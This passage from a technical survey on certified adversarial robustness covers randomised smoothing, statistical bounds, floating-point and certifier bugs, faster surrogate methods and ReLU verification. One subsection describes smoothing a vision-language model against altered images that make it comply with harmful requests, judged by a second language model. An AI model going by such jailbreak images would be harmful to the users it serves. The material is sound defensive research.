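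3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the true probability of the class.
4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above 1/2, return the class with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

The algorithm uses separate samples because the class that wins a sample is usually slightly overrepresented in it, so counting the same copies again would tend to overestimate its probability.

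The bound in step 3 comes from Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. It is the value of $p$ for which a count of $k$ or more would be a rare event, with probability exactly $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, p) \ge k\big) = \alpha.$$

If the true probability were lower than this, such a high count would be even less likely. The user chooses the failure probability $\alpha$, and Cohen and colleagues mostly use 0.001.

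When all 100,000 copies agree, the equation becomes $p^{100{,}000} = 0.001$, so the lower bound is $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$ and the radius is $3.81\sigma$. Other counts give smaller radii:

| Copies in the chosen class, out of 100,000 | Lower bound on $p_A$ at α = 0.001 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | radius 3.81σ |
| 99,000 | 0.98899 | radius 2.29σ |
| 80,000 | 0.7961 | radius 0.83σ |
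| 50,200 | 0.4971 | abstain |

Sampling error reduces the certified radius only slightly in the middle of this range. With 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agreeing, the radius is $2.29\sigma$, compared with $2.33\sigma$ for an exact probability of 0.99. The reduction is much larger at the top of the range. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite radius, but 100,000 samples can never certify more than $3.81\sigma$. Certifying $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000 samples, all of which must agree, which is partly why smoothing is slow.

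### What is random

The smoothed classifier is deterministic. For a given $f$, $\sigma$ and $x$, the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ are fixed, and so are the prediction and the radius in the theorem. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as converting class probabilities into a deterministic guarantee. Randomness enters only when someone estimates those probabilities from a sample.

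Two runs on the same input can therefore give different results. If $p_A$ is 0.99, the count varies by about 31 from run to run, and most runs return a radius between $2.27\sigma$ and $2.31\sigma$. The difference is more visible near the threshold for issuing a certificate, which is 50,490 agreeing copies. If $p_A$ is 0.505, the algorithm certifies the input in about half of its runs and abstains in the rest.

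A false certificate is a more serious problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that the algorithm issues one with probability at most $\alpha$ for any given input. Certifying 10,000 inputs at $\alpha = 0.001$ could therefore produce up to 10 false certificates on average. The actual number is probably lower because the theorem assumes the worst possible base classifier, and the prediction may be constant within the claimed radius even when the sample overstates $p_A$.

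The parameter $\alpha$ bounds how often the procedure issues a false certificate across all inputs, including those on which it abstains. This is different from the chance that an issued certificate is false. Suppose $\alpha = 0.001$ and a classifier isn't robust on any of 10,000 inputs at the radius of interest. The algorithm might still issue a few certificates at that radius, up to 10 in expectation, and all of them would be false.

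### Does a small failure probability matter?

The chance of a false certificate hardly matters when measuring a classifier on a test set. Cohen and colleagues show how to correct certified accuracy for possible false certificates. On CIFAR-10, their classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ had a measured certified accuracy of 61% at radius 0.25. Applying their correction to the 10,000 test images gives a true certified accuracy of at least 60.8%, with at most a 0.1% chance that this bound is wrong.

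A system that makes decisions based on individual certificates is a harder case. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the guarantee doesn't rule out an almost certain chance of at least one false certificate among 10,000 inputs. An attacker might also be able to resubmit the same input until the random sample favours them. Using the same noise every time makes the answer repeatable, but the statistical bound assumes that the noise is independent of the input, and an attacker who learns the noise can choose an input to suit it.

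A user can make $\alpha$ tiny without shrinking the certified radius much, which is the usual reply to this objection. To keep the chance of any false certificate among 10,000 inputs below 0.1%, a user can set $\alpha$ to $10^{-7}$. The radius for a unanimous sample then falls from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.60\sigma$. At $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ it is $3.53\sigma$, and the radius for 99,000 agreeing copies falls from $2.29\sigma$ to about $2.26\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to $\alpha$.

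This seems to settle sampling error, but $\alpha$ doesn't account for any other errors, such as faults in the random numbers, the arithmetic or the code. There is little reason to think those faults are as rare as one in a billion.

Ordinary predictions are random too, because a deployed system can't compute $g$ exactly either. Cohen and colleagues give a prediction algorithm that takes a smaller sample than certification does and abstains unless one class is clearly ahead. The probability that it returns a different class from $g$ is at most $\alpha$. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the algorithm abstain often, without changing the prediction of $g$, by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that makes the top two classes almost equally likely under the noise.

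### Weak random numbers

The guarantee also assumes that the noise is Gaussian. Computers usually generate this noise with a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program whose output is supposed to look random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) showed that someone who tampers with the generator can make smoothing overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The change was small, and NIST's recommended randomness tests did not detect it.

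Taking more samples or lowering $\alpha$ doesn't help, because the samples come from the wrong distribution. The attacker needs access to the software that supplies the random numbers, so this is a supply-chain attack that the sender of a spam email couldn't carry out. It matters most when one party certifies a model using tools or hardware from another. Dahiya and colleagues want NIST to update its tests with machine learning in mind.

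### Smoothing without sampling

One way to remove the randomness is to try every possible value of the noise. This is infeasible with independent noise on each pixel, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) introduces a kind of noise for ℓ1 perturbations that needs at most a few thousand combinations.

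Their method replaces each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a coarser one. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise. If $\lambda$ is at least 0.5, the method draws one threshold $s_i$ for pixel $i$, uniformly between 0 and $2\lambda$. A threshold below 1 splits the range into two intervals, and the pixel becomes the midpoint of its interval. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, a pixel of 0.40 becomes 0.35. If the threshold is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its value was. For $\lambda$ below 0.5, the method uses several thresholds per pixel.

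Suppose that $\lambda = 0.5$ and an attacker changes the pixel from 0.40 to 0.45. The base classifier sees a difference only if the threshold falls between those two values, which has a probability of 5%. In general the probability is $|\delta_i|/2\lambda$. The chance that any pixel looks different is at most the sum of these,

$$\sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda},$$

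so no class's share of the vote can change by more than this amount. If the top class leads the runner-up by a share $d$, the certified ℓ1 radius is $\lambda d$.

The sum is a valid bound even if the thresholds depend on each other, which makes the method practical. Levine and Feizi give each pixel a fixed offset, stored with the classifier, and add the same random number to every offset, wrapping around at $2\lambda$. Pixel values have only 256 levels, so the shared number needs only $2\lambda \times 255$ possible values. The algorithm tries all of them to obtain the exact vote shares. This takes 255 evaluations of the network with $\lambda = 0.5$ and about 3,100 at the highest noise level in their experiments.

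Ordinary additive noise doesn't allow this shortcut. Levine and Feizi give an example with two pixels, where the base classifier checks whether the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same noise to both pixels doesn't change their difference, so the classifier always returns yes for $(0.8, 0.2)$ and no for $(0.6, 0.4)$. The yes vote falls from 100% to 0% over an ℓ1 distance of 0.4, but the bound for independent noise of the same strength allows a change of only 40 percentage points.

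On CIFAR-10, the deterministic method had a certified accuracy of 36% at ℓ1 radius 4, compared with 27% for the best earlier smoothing method. At radius 0.5, the figures were 72% and 71%. The deterministic method was also faster, taking 0.41 seconds per image at the highest noise level instead of 13.44. Removing the sampling error explains only part of the gain in accuracy. At high noise levels, most of the gain came from the new kind of noise, which is easier for the base classifier to handle.

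The method needs input values to be limited to a fixed number of levels, which is a mild restriction for images because an attacker's image file has the same levels. The restriction to ℓ1 is more serious. Levine and Feizi left other norms as an open question, and *Lipschitz Thinking* still describes certificates from Gaussian smoothing as probabilistic.

### Rounding errors

Cohen and colleagues' proof uses real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that this difference can produce false certificates that are not caused by unlucky sampling.

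Their simplest example is a classifier for a single number $x$ that checks whether $(x - a) + a = x$, with $a = 210/255 \approx 0.82$. This is always true in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic, subtracting $a$ and adding it back sometimes changes the last digits. The equation nearly always holds when $x$ is a noisy copy of $a$, but it held for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The standard procedure with $\sigma = 0.5$ certified the prediction at $a$ to a radius of 1.26, even though the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away. That radius came from a looser statistical bound than Clopper–Pearson, which would have given 1.9.

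The theorem relies on overlap between the noise clouds around neighbouring inputs. In floating-point arithmetic, adding noise to a value $a$ can produce only some numbers, and these differ slightly from the ones reachable from a neighbouring value. Over the thousands of values in an image, these small differences add up until the two clouds barely overlap. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that exploits this on CIFAR-10. It had a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images (with the ten classes merged into two), even though every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use the trick to fake robustness on a test set it knows in advance.

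Their remedy is to round every noisy image to whole pixel levels and draw the rounded noise directly, using integers. On the example above, the corrected procedure certifies a valid radius of only 0.6. It took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image when it reused one set of noise for the whole test set, and 31.70 seconds when it drew new noise for each image. The standard procedure took 9.82 seconds. Reusing noise leaves $\alpha$ unchanged for each image, but the failures are no longer independent, so several certificates could be false at once. The correction for certified accuracy described earlier assumes independence, so it would no longer apply.

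The false certificates came from classifiers designed to cause them. On the ordinary networks that Voráček and Hein tested, the corrected certified accuracies were within about half a percentage point of the standard ones, so these findings don't suggest that published smoothing results are badly wrong.

### Flaws in a deterministic certifier

Deterministic methods have no failure probability $\alpha$, but rounding errors can still make their certificates false. Voráček and Hein cite earlier work in which this happened to exact verifiers, and they consider the problem fixable. Programming errors can be just as harmful.

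Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues that bounds a network's Lipschitz constant and compares it with the margin. They found three flaws:

- For networks with small weights in some layers, a bug made the computed Lipschitz constant far too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's output essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ℓ2 radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.
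- When all of a network's scores were equal, the certifier declared the prediction robust at any radius. The margin is zero in this case, so the correct radius is also zero. An attacker who knows the network can search for inputs that produce such scores.
- For extremely small weights, rounding made the Lipschitz constant exactly zero, which would imply an infinite radius.

The method itself was also a problem, because it approximated each layer's Lipschitz constant from below, and a certificate requires an upper bound. Under the ℓ2 norm, this constant is the most that the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The certifier estimated it by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector and measures the stretch. No vector is stretched by more than the maximum, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the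 other alone, the true value is 2, but power iteration starting from $(1, 1)$ gives 1.58 and then 1.96.

Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and undoes the repeated squaring with further roots. On the same matrix it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, all safe bounds.

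They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks a mathematical proof of the code, and used exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly. On an MNIST network, their certifier verified 95.74% of test predictions at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, its certified accuracy was 35.95%, which was 0.22 percentage points lower than the unverified certifier's figure for the same network.

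The restriction to simple networks lowers accuracy much more. The verified certifier handles only fully connected networks without constant terms, and the best unverified result on CIFAR-10 at that radius was 78.1%. Computing the Lipschitz bounds for the CIFAR-10 network took hours, but this is done only once, and certifying each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain despite the machine-checked proof.

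## The running time of a smoothing certificate

Randomised smoothing takes about two minutes to certify one ImageNet photograph, far longer than Tobler and colleagues' certifier. Almost all of that time goes on forward passes, each a single run of the network on one input. Cohen and colleagues typically use 100,100 forward passes for a certificate, compared with one for an ordinary prediction.

On an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, their certificates took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a 50-layer one. Each forward pass took only about 0.15 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet, so the certificates were slow because they needed so many passes. Newer hardware has helped less than one might expect, partly because researchers also use larger networks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*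 reports 9.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and 123.5 seconds on ImageNet with a vision transformer, both on an A100, a data-centre processor. Small devices are far slower. A Raspberry Pi 4 needed 691 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, even with SqueezeNet, a compact network.

### Predicting and certifying

A deployed smoothed classifier can return a prediction without a radius, which is much faster. Using 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues' prediction algorithm took 0.15 seconds per image and was right on 65% of images. This is about 700 times faster than certifying, but it still takes 100 times as much computation as an ordinary classifier.

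Someone who only wants to publish a certified accuracy can therefore certify a test set once and use the faster algorithm from then on. But when a decision depends on the radius of an individual input, such as a suspicious email, certifying that input takes the full running time.

At 15 seconds per image, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Researchers therefore often certify only a subset. Cohen and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images, so their certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. A difference of one or two points between methods tested on so few images is weak evidence that one is better.

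### Why large radii are so expensive

When all $n$ noisy copies agree, the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. Solving for $n$ gives the number of unanimous copies needed for a radius $R$:

$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln \Phi(R/\sigma)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{1 - \Phi(R/\sigma)}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.001$ the numerator is 6.9. The denominator is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than $R/\sigma$ standard deviations above the mean, and it shrinks faster than exponentially as $R$ grows.

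| Radius | Unanimous copies needed at α = 0.001 | Time per ImageNet image at 1.1 ms per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 0.04 seconds |
| 2σ | 301 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3σ | about 5,100 | 6 seconds |
| 4σ | about 218,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5σ | about 24 million | 7 hours |

Cohen and colleagues quote roughly 100,000 samples for 4σ, which is the right order of magnitude but less than half of what their formula gives. Both figures assume the best case, in which every noisy copy gets the same label. If one copy gets a different label, the requirement for 4σ rises to about 292,000 samples.

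Adding more noise is usually the only practical way to reach a large radius. A radius of 3 is 3σ when $\sigma = 1$, but it is 6σ when $\sigma = 0.5$, which would take about 7 billion noisy copies, all classified the same way. More noise lowers clean accuracy, so a large radius requires either more computing time or accepting more wrong predictions.

### Denoising each copy first

A base classifier that handles noise better labels the noisy copies more consistently, which gives larger radii at the same $\sigma$. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) achieved this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures. The diffusion model cleans each noisy copy in one step, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. Because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, the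 guarantee is unchanged. The classifier needs no training on noisy images, so researchers can use a strong existing one.

The drawback is that each of the 100,000 passes now includes a run of a large image generator. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives running times and certified accuracies on ImageNet for this method and for DensePure, a later method that repeats the denoising with different random seeds and takes a vote. The accuracies below for plain smoothing are those Cohen and colleagues originally reported.

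| Method | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1 | At radius 2 | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | 37% | 19% | 3.0 |
| One denoising step | 54.3% | 29.5% | 25.6 |
| DensePure | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36.5 |

The classifiers also differ, so the denoiser may not explain all of the gain. Still, DensePure more than doubles certified accuracy at radius 2, but takes about twelve times as long. Even the faster of the two diffusion methods takes 25.6 minutes per image, or almost nine days for a subset of 500 images.

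### Taking fewer samples

Many inputs don't need 100,000 samples. If a user only wants to know whether the radius is at least 1σ, 40 noisy copies are enough, provided the classifier gives them all the same label. Knowing when to stop is difficult because someone who recomputes the Clopper–Pearson bound after every batch, and stops as soon as it is high enough, has many chances to get lucky. The overall chance of a false certificate then exceeds $\alpha$.

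One solution is to fix the sample size for each input in advance. Chen and colleagues (2022) use a small first sample to estimate how much radius an input would lose with fewer copies, then choose the smallest number that keeps the loss within a set limit.

Voráček (2024) instead uses confidence sequences, which are lower bounds that hold at every sample size at once, with a total failure probability of $\alpha$, so the user can stop at any time. One simple construction allows a failure probability of $\alpha/2$ at the first check, $\alpha/4$ at the second and so on, which never adds up to more than $\alpha$. If the first check comes after 100 copies and all get the same label, the certified radius is already 1.45σ.

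*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares both methods with ordinary smoothing on an A100, at $\sigma = 0.5$ and with noise added during training:

| Sampling method | CIFAR-10: seconds | CIFAR-10: certified accuracy at 0.5 | ImageNet: seconds | ImageNet: certified accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 100,000 copies | 9.8 | 41.4% | 123.5 | 45.4% |
| Input-specific sample sizes | 6.6 | 39.3% | 109.9 | 41.0% |
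| Confidence sequences | 1.2 | 40.9% | 24.9 | 45.6% |

Confidence sequences are five to eight times faster here, with almost no loss of accuracy. Both methods compute the radius from real noisy copies of the input, so it is still a proved radius with a failure probability of $\alpha$.

A cruder option is to use a smaller sample for every input. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), Seferis, Wu and colleagues derive a rule for what this costs. If the top class's probability is above 0.7 for nearly all inputs, the average radius from $n$ samples, as a share of the average radius from unlimited samples, is about

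$$1 - \frac{1.64\,z}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z$ is 3.29 at $\alpha = 0.001$. This gives 46% for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000, 95% for 10,000 and 98% for 100,000. Cutting the sample from 100,000 to 1,000 therefore saves 99% of the work and loses about 16% of the average radius. The rule is an approximation for planning, and each certificate still comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound.

*Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) reports separate measurements on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$. The average radius was 0.206 with 100 samples and 0.435 with 100,000, a ratio of 47%, as the rule predicts. But 100 samples can't certify a radius above 1.5σ, or 0.375 in this case, even if they all get the same label. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 therefore fell from 43.1% with 100,000 samples to zero with 100.

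Another way to speed up certification is to make each forward pass faster, for example by removing some of the network's weights or storing them less precisely. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) point out in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* that this changes the model, so the original guarantee may no longer hold. The theorem still applies to the compressed network, but certifying it requires new samples. Ugare and colleagues reduce this work by reusing information from the original network's certification.

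### Sample counts for vision-language models

Sampling takes even more computation for vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. Seferis and colleagues applied smoothing to one such model, LLaVA 1.6, to defend against altered images that make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They add noise only to the image. A second language model, Gemma 2, then classifies each answer as harmful or harmless, and the majority label serves as the predicted class. The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the prompt.

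With 100 samples, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 samples and about half of the radius with 10,000. Certified accuracy was around 10% lower than with 1,000 samples and around 15% lower than with 10,000. On four A100s, a certificate took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000. At the rate for 1,000 samples, the 100,000 samples common in image classification would take more than an hour for each prompt. The model can process many noisy images in parallel, so the time stayed near 1.6 seconds up to about 50 samples.

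Seferis and colleagues describe reductions of two to three orders of magnitude as having minimal loss. That seems too generous when the loss is half the radius. Still, a small certificate computed in three seconds may be more useful than a large one that takes too long to compute.

They also prove that the certificate remains valid for the true majority, not just the judge's, if the judge is wrong less than half the time. The proof assumes that the judge is as likely to label a harmful answer harmless as to label a harmless answer harmful. Suppose instead that 40% of the answers are harmless and the judge recognises all of them, but also accepts a third of the harmful ones. Its error rate is only 20%, yet it labels 60% of the answers harmless when most are harmful. The certificate still correctly guarantees that the judge's majority verdict won't change, but that verdict is wrong.

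### Predicting the vote with another network

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by training a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image what share of its noisy copies the base classifier would assign to each class. To certify an image, they classify 100 noisy copies and check that the most common class matches the surrogate's top class. They then multiply the surrogate's predicted share for that class by 100,000 and put the result into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a real count.

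Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a surrogate took 18 to 25 milliseconds, depending on the surrogate's size, compared with 11.5 seconds by sampling. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the smallest surrogate gave a certified accuracy of 42.3% at radius 0.5, close to the 43.1% from sampling. Preparing the training data took 180 to 190 hours, about as long as certifying 57,000 to 60,000 images by sampling, so the method saves time only for someone who certifies more images than that.

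The resulting radius is an estimate, and nothing corrects for the surrogate's errors, since the Clopper–Pearson formula accounts only for sampling error. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and $0.5$, the surrogates overestimated the sampled radius on 19% to 23% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. A sampled radius is slightly too small, but by only about 2% on average with 100,000 copies, so many of these larger radii probably exceed what the theorem guarantees. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate's estimates need stronger mathematical support.

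RRISE adds a correction for the surrogate's errors. Park and colleagues start from a copy of the base classifier and retrain its final part to predict the vote. They then take a separate set of calibration images, sample noisy copies of each, and measure how far the surrogate's top probability exceeds the Clopper–Pearson bound. From these differences they choose a safety margin $\delta$ that is large enough for all but a small fraction $\gamma$ of images. For a new image with a top probability of $q$, the radius is

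$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q - \delta).$$

If the surrogate outputs 0.97 and the safety margin is 0.05, for example, the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.92) = 1.41\sigma$.

RRISE replaces up to 10,000 forward passes with one, and its certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of that achieved by sampling. The time saved makes up for the preparation time after about 100,000 inputs. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, RRISE's certified accuracy was 1.23 to 1.91 times that of Accelerated Smoothing.

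The proof of the RRISE radius assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Its failure probability $\gamma$ is an average over inputs, whereas the $\alpha$ of ordinary smoothing applies to each input separately. $\gamma$ is also harder to reduce. Ordinary smoothing can reach $\alpha = 10^{-7}$ with a slightly smaller radius, but RRISE would need about ten million calibration images to reach $\gamma = 10^{-7}$.

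The assumption is a serious problem for security, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and need not stay within the calibration distribution. Another problem is that Park and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball, but the answers at deployment come from the surrogate, which is an ordinary network. An attacker who moves an image within the ball can't change the smoothed classifier's answer but might change the surrogate's. The surrogate matches the smoothed classifier with high probability when its calibrated radius is positive, but that result relies on the same assumption about the inputs.

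### Replacing the noise with a formula

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, published in April 2026, needs neither a second network nor training on noisy images. It works as follows:

1. Run the clean image through the network once and compute how its features, the values that enter the last layer, respond to each pixel.
2. Assume that this response is linear. Gaussian noise on the pixels then gives approximately Gaussian class scores, whose mean and spread have a formula. The formula also includes some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
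3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes no further forward passes. Count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and compute the radius from this count in the usual way.

On an A100, this reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On the Raspberry Pi with SqueezeNet, the time fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds, a 494-fold speedup.

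The radius in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* is an estimate, although the paper describes its results as formal guarantees. The paper proves that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the class scores vary little. The proof covers only the third step, and the algorithm doesn't subtract anything for the remaining error. The paper also doesn't bound the error from assuming a linear response, which can be large at the noise levels smoothing uses.

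The paper's results suggest that these errors matter. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, with networks trained without noise, real sampling gave a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0 and 0.8% at radius 0.5. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported 85.4% and 81.1%, which the paper presents as an improvement. Both methods are supposed to measure how often the base classifier gives the right answer under noise, and with 100,000 real noisy copies per image, sampling error can't explain the 77-point gap at radius 0.

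The radii don't apply to the original network without noise either. Cohen and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the same design and found it much less robust than their smoothed classifiers. Even the smoothed classifiers had certified accuracies far below 81% at radius 0.5.

### A formula on top of a pretrained encoder

GENELLIPS, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues introduced in May 2026, doesn't use noise. They start with a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features. They fine-tune it so that the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud, then fit an ellipsoid to each cloud. A new image gets the label of the nearest ellipsoid, with adjustments for the ellipsoid's size and how common the class is.

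The resulting scores are quadratic functions of the features, so the radius in feature space has a formula:

$$r = \frac{m}{c + \sqrt{c^2 + \lambda m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the margin, $2c$ bounds how fast the margin changes at this point, and $\lambda$ accounts for curvature that could help an attacker. When $\lambda = 0$, the formula becomes $m/2c$, as for a linear classifier. Dividing $r$ by the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image converts it into a radius in pixels.

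In practice, the proof fails at this last step because Emmanouilidis and colleagues only estimate the encoder's Lipschitz constant. They use CLEVER, which samples gradients near the image and extrapolates to their likely maximum. The estimate can be too low, as can estimates from the power iteration that Tobler and colleagues criticised. If the true constant is 20% higher than the estimate, the reported radius is 20% too large. The published radii are therefore estimates, although the same formula would give a proved radius if it used a proved upper bound on the constant.

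The reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 are high, at 90.1% on clean images and 78.2% at ℓ2 radius 0.5. On ImageNet, GENELLIPS reached 45.7% at radius 1, lower than both diffusion methods. It took 2.7 minutes per image there, about one-ninth as long as smoothing with one denoising step, but only 10% less time than plain smoothing.

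## Verification and the size of the network

A verifier tries to certify a trained network's predictions without changing the network, adding noise or sampling. But the computation this takes can double with each extra neuron.

### Why the problem is hard

Most verifiers target networks built from ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's outputs and returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. For an input $x$ with label $y$, the verifier compares the score $f_y$ with the score $f_i$ of every other class and looks for the smallest gap an attacker can reach:

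$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big(f_y(x+\delta) - f_i(x+\delta)\big).$$

If the smallest gap is positive for every $i$, the input has a certificate at $\epsilon$. Nearly all of this work uses the ℓ∞ norm.

A ReLU neuron is stable if its sum keeps the same sign under every allowed perturbation. It then always passes the sum on unchanged or always returns zero. If every neuron is stable, the network is linear throughout the ball, and the formula for linear classifiers gives the exact answer. The verifier must consider two cases for each unstable neuron, so $k$ unstable neurons give up to $2^k$ combinations, each an easy linear problem. With 30 unstable neurons, there can be more than a billion combinations.

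Probably no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed adversarial example by running the network on it, but an algorithm that always decided quickly whether one exists could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

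One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems that encode 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A neuron for the clause above could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$, which is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Subtracting the outputs of all such neurons from 1 gives a network output that reaches 1 only if every clause is true, and a second output rules out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Finding an input that meets both conditions is the same as solving the formula.

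NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many images are far easier to verify. The difficulty also depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons. For example, Relusplitter, another set of problems in the competition, rewrites a network to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify.

### Interval bounds

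Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids the separate cases by computing a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, then its weighted sums have

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the limits for the next layer. The whole computation costs about as much as two forward passes.

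Take a toy network with two inputs, both 0 in the original image, and a perturbation limit of 1. Its hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and the margin between the two classes is $2.5 - h_1 - h_2$. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so both neurons lie between 0 and 2, and IBP puts the margin between −1.5 and 2.5. That isn't enough for a certificate, although the true margin never falls below 0.5. The bound is too low because $h_1$ reaches 2 only at $(1, 1)$ and $h_2$ only at $(1, -1)$. Intervals carry no information about which values can occur together.

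The simplest case of this is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1. The result is always 0, but each term has the interval $[0, 1]$, and subtracting one interval from the other gives $[-1, 1]$. Intervals aren't always loose. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) gives the example $2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each input appears only once, so there is no dependency for interval arithmetic to ignore, and the interval $[0, 2]$ is exact.

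Depth makes the bounds looser. Suppose one layer replaces two values with their sum and difference, and the next layer recovers the original values by taking half the sum and half the difference of its inputs. If the original values lie in $[-1, 1]$, the interval bounds are $[-2, 2]$ after both the first and second layers, so the final bounds are twice as wide as they should be. Ten such pairs of layers make them 1,024 times too wide. Adding large enough constants can keep all the neurons positive, so that ReLU changes nothing. Real networks are less extreme, but the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with depth, according to work that Mao and colleagues cite.

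### Linear and semidefinite bounds

Linear relaxation, the idea behind a method called CROWN, keeps some of the lost information by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of numbers. Suppose a neuron's sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

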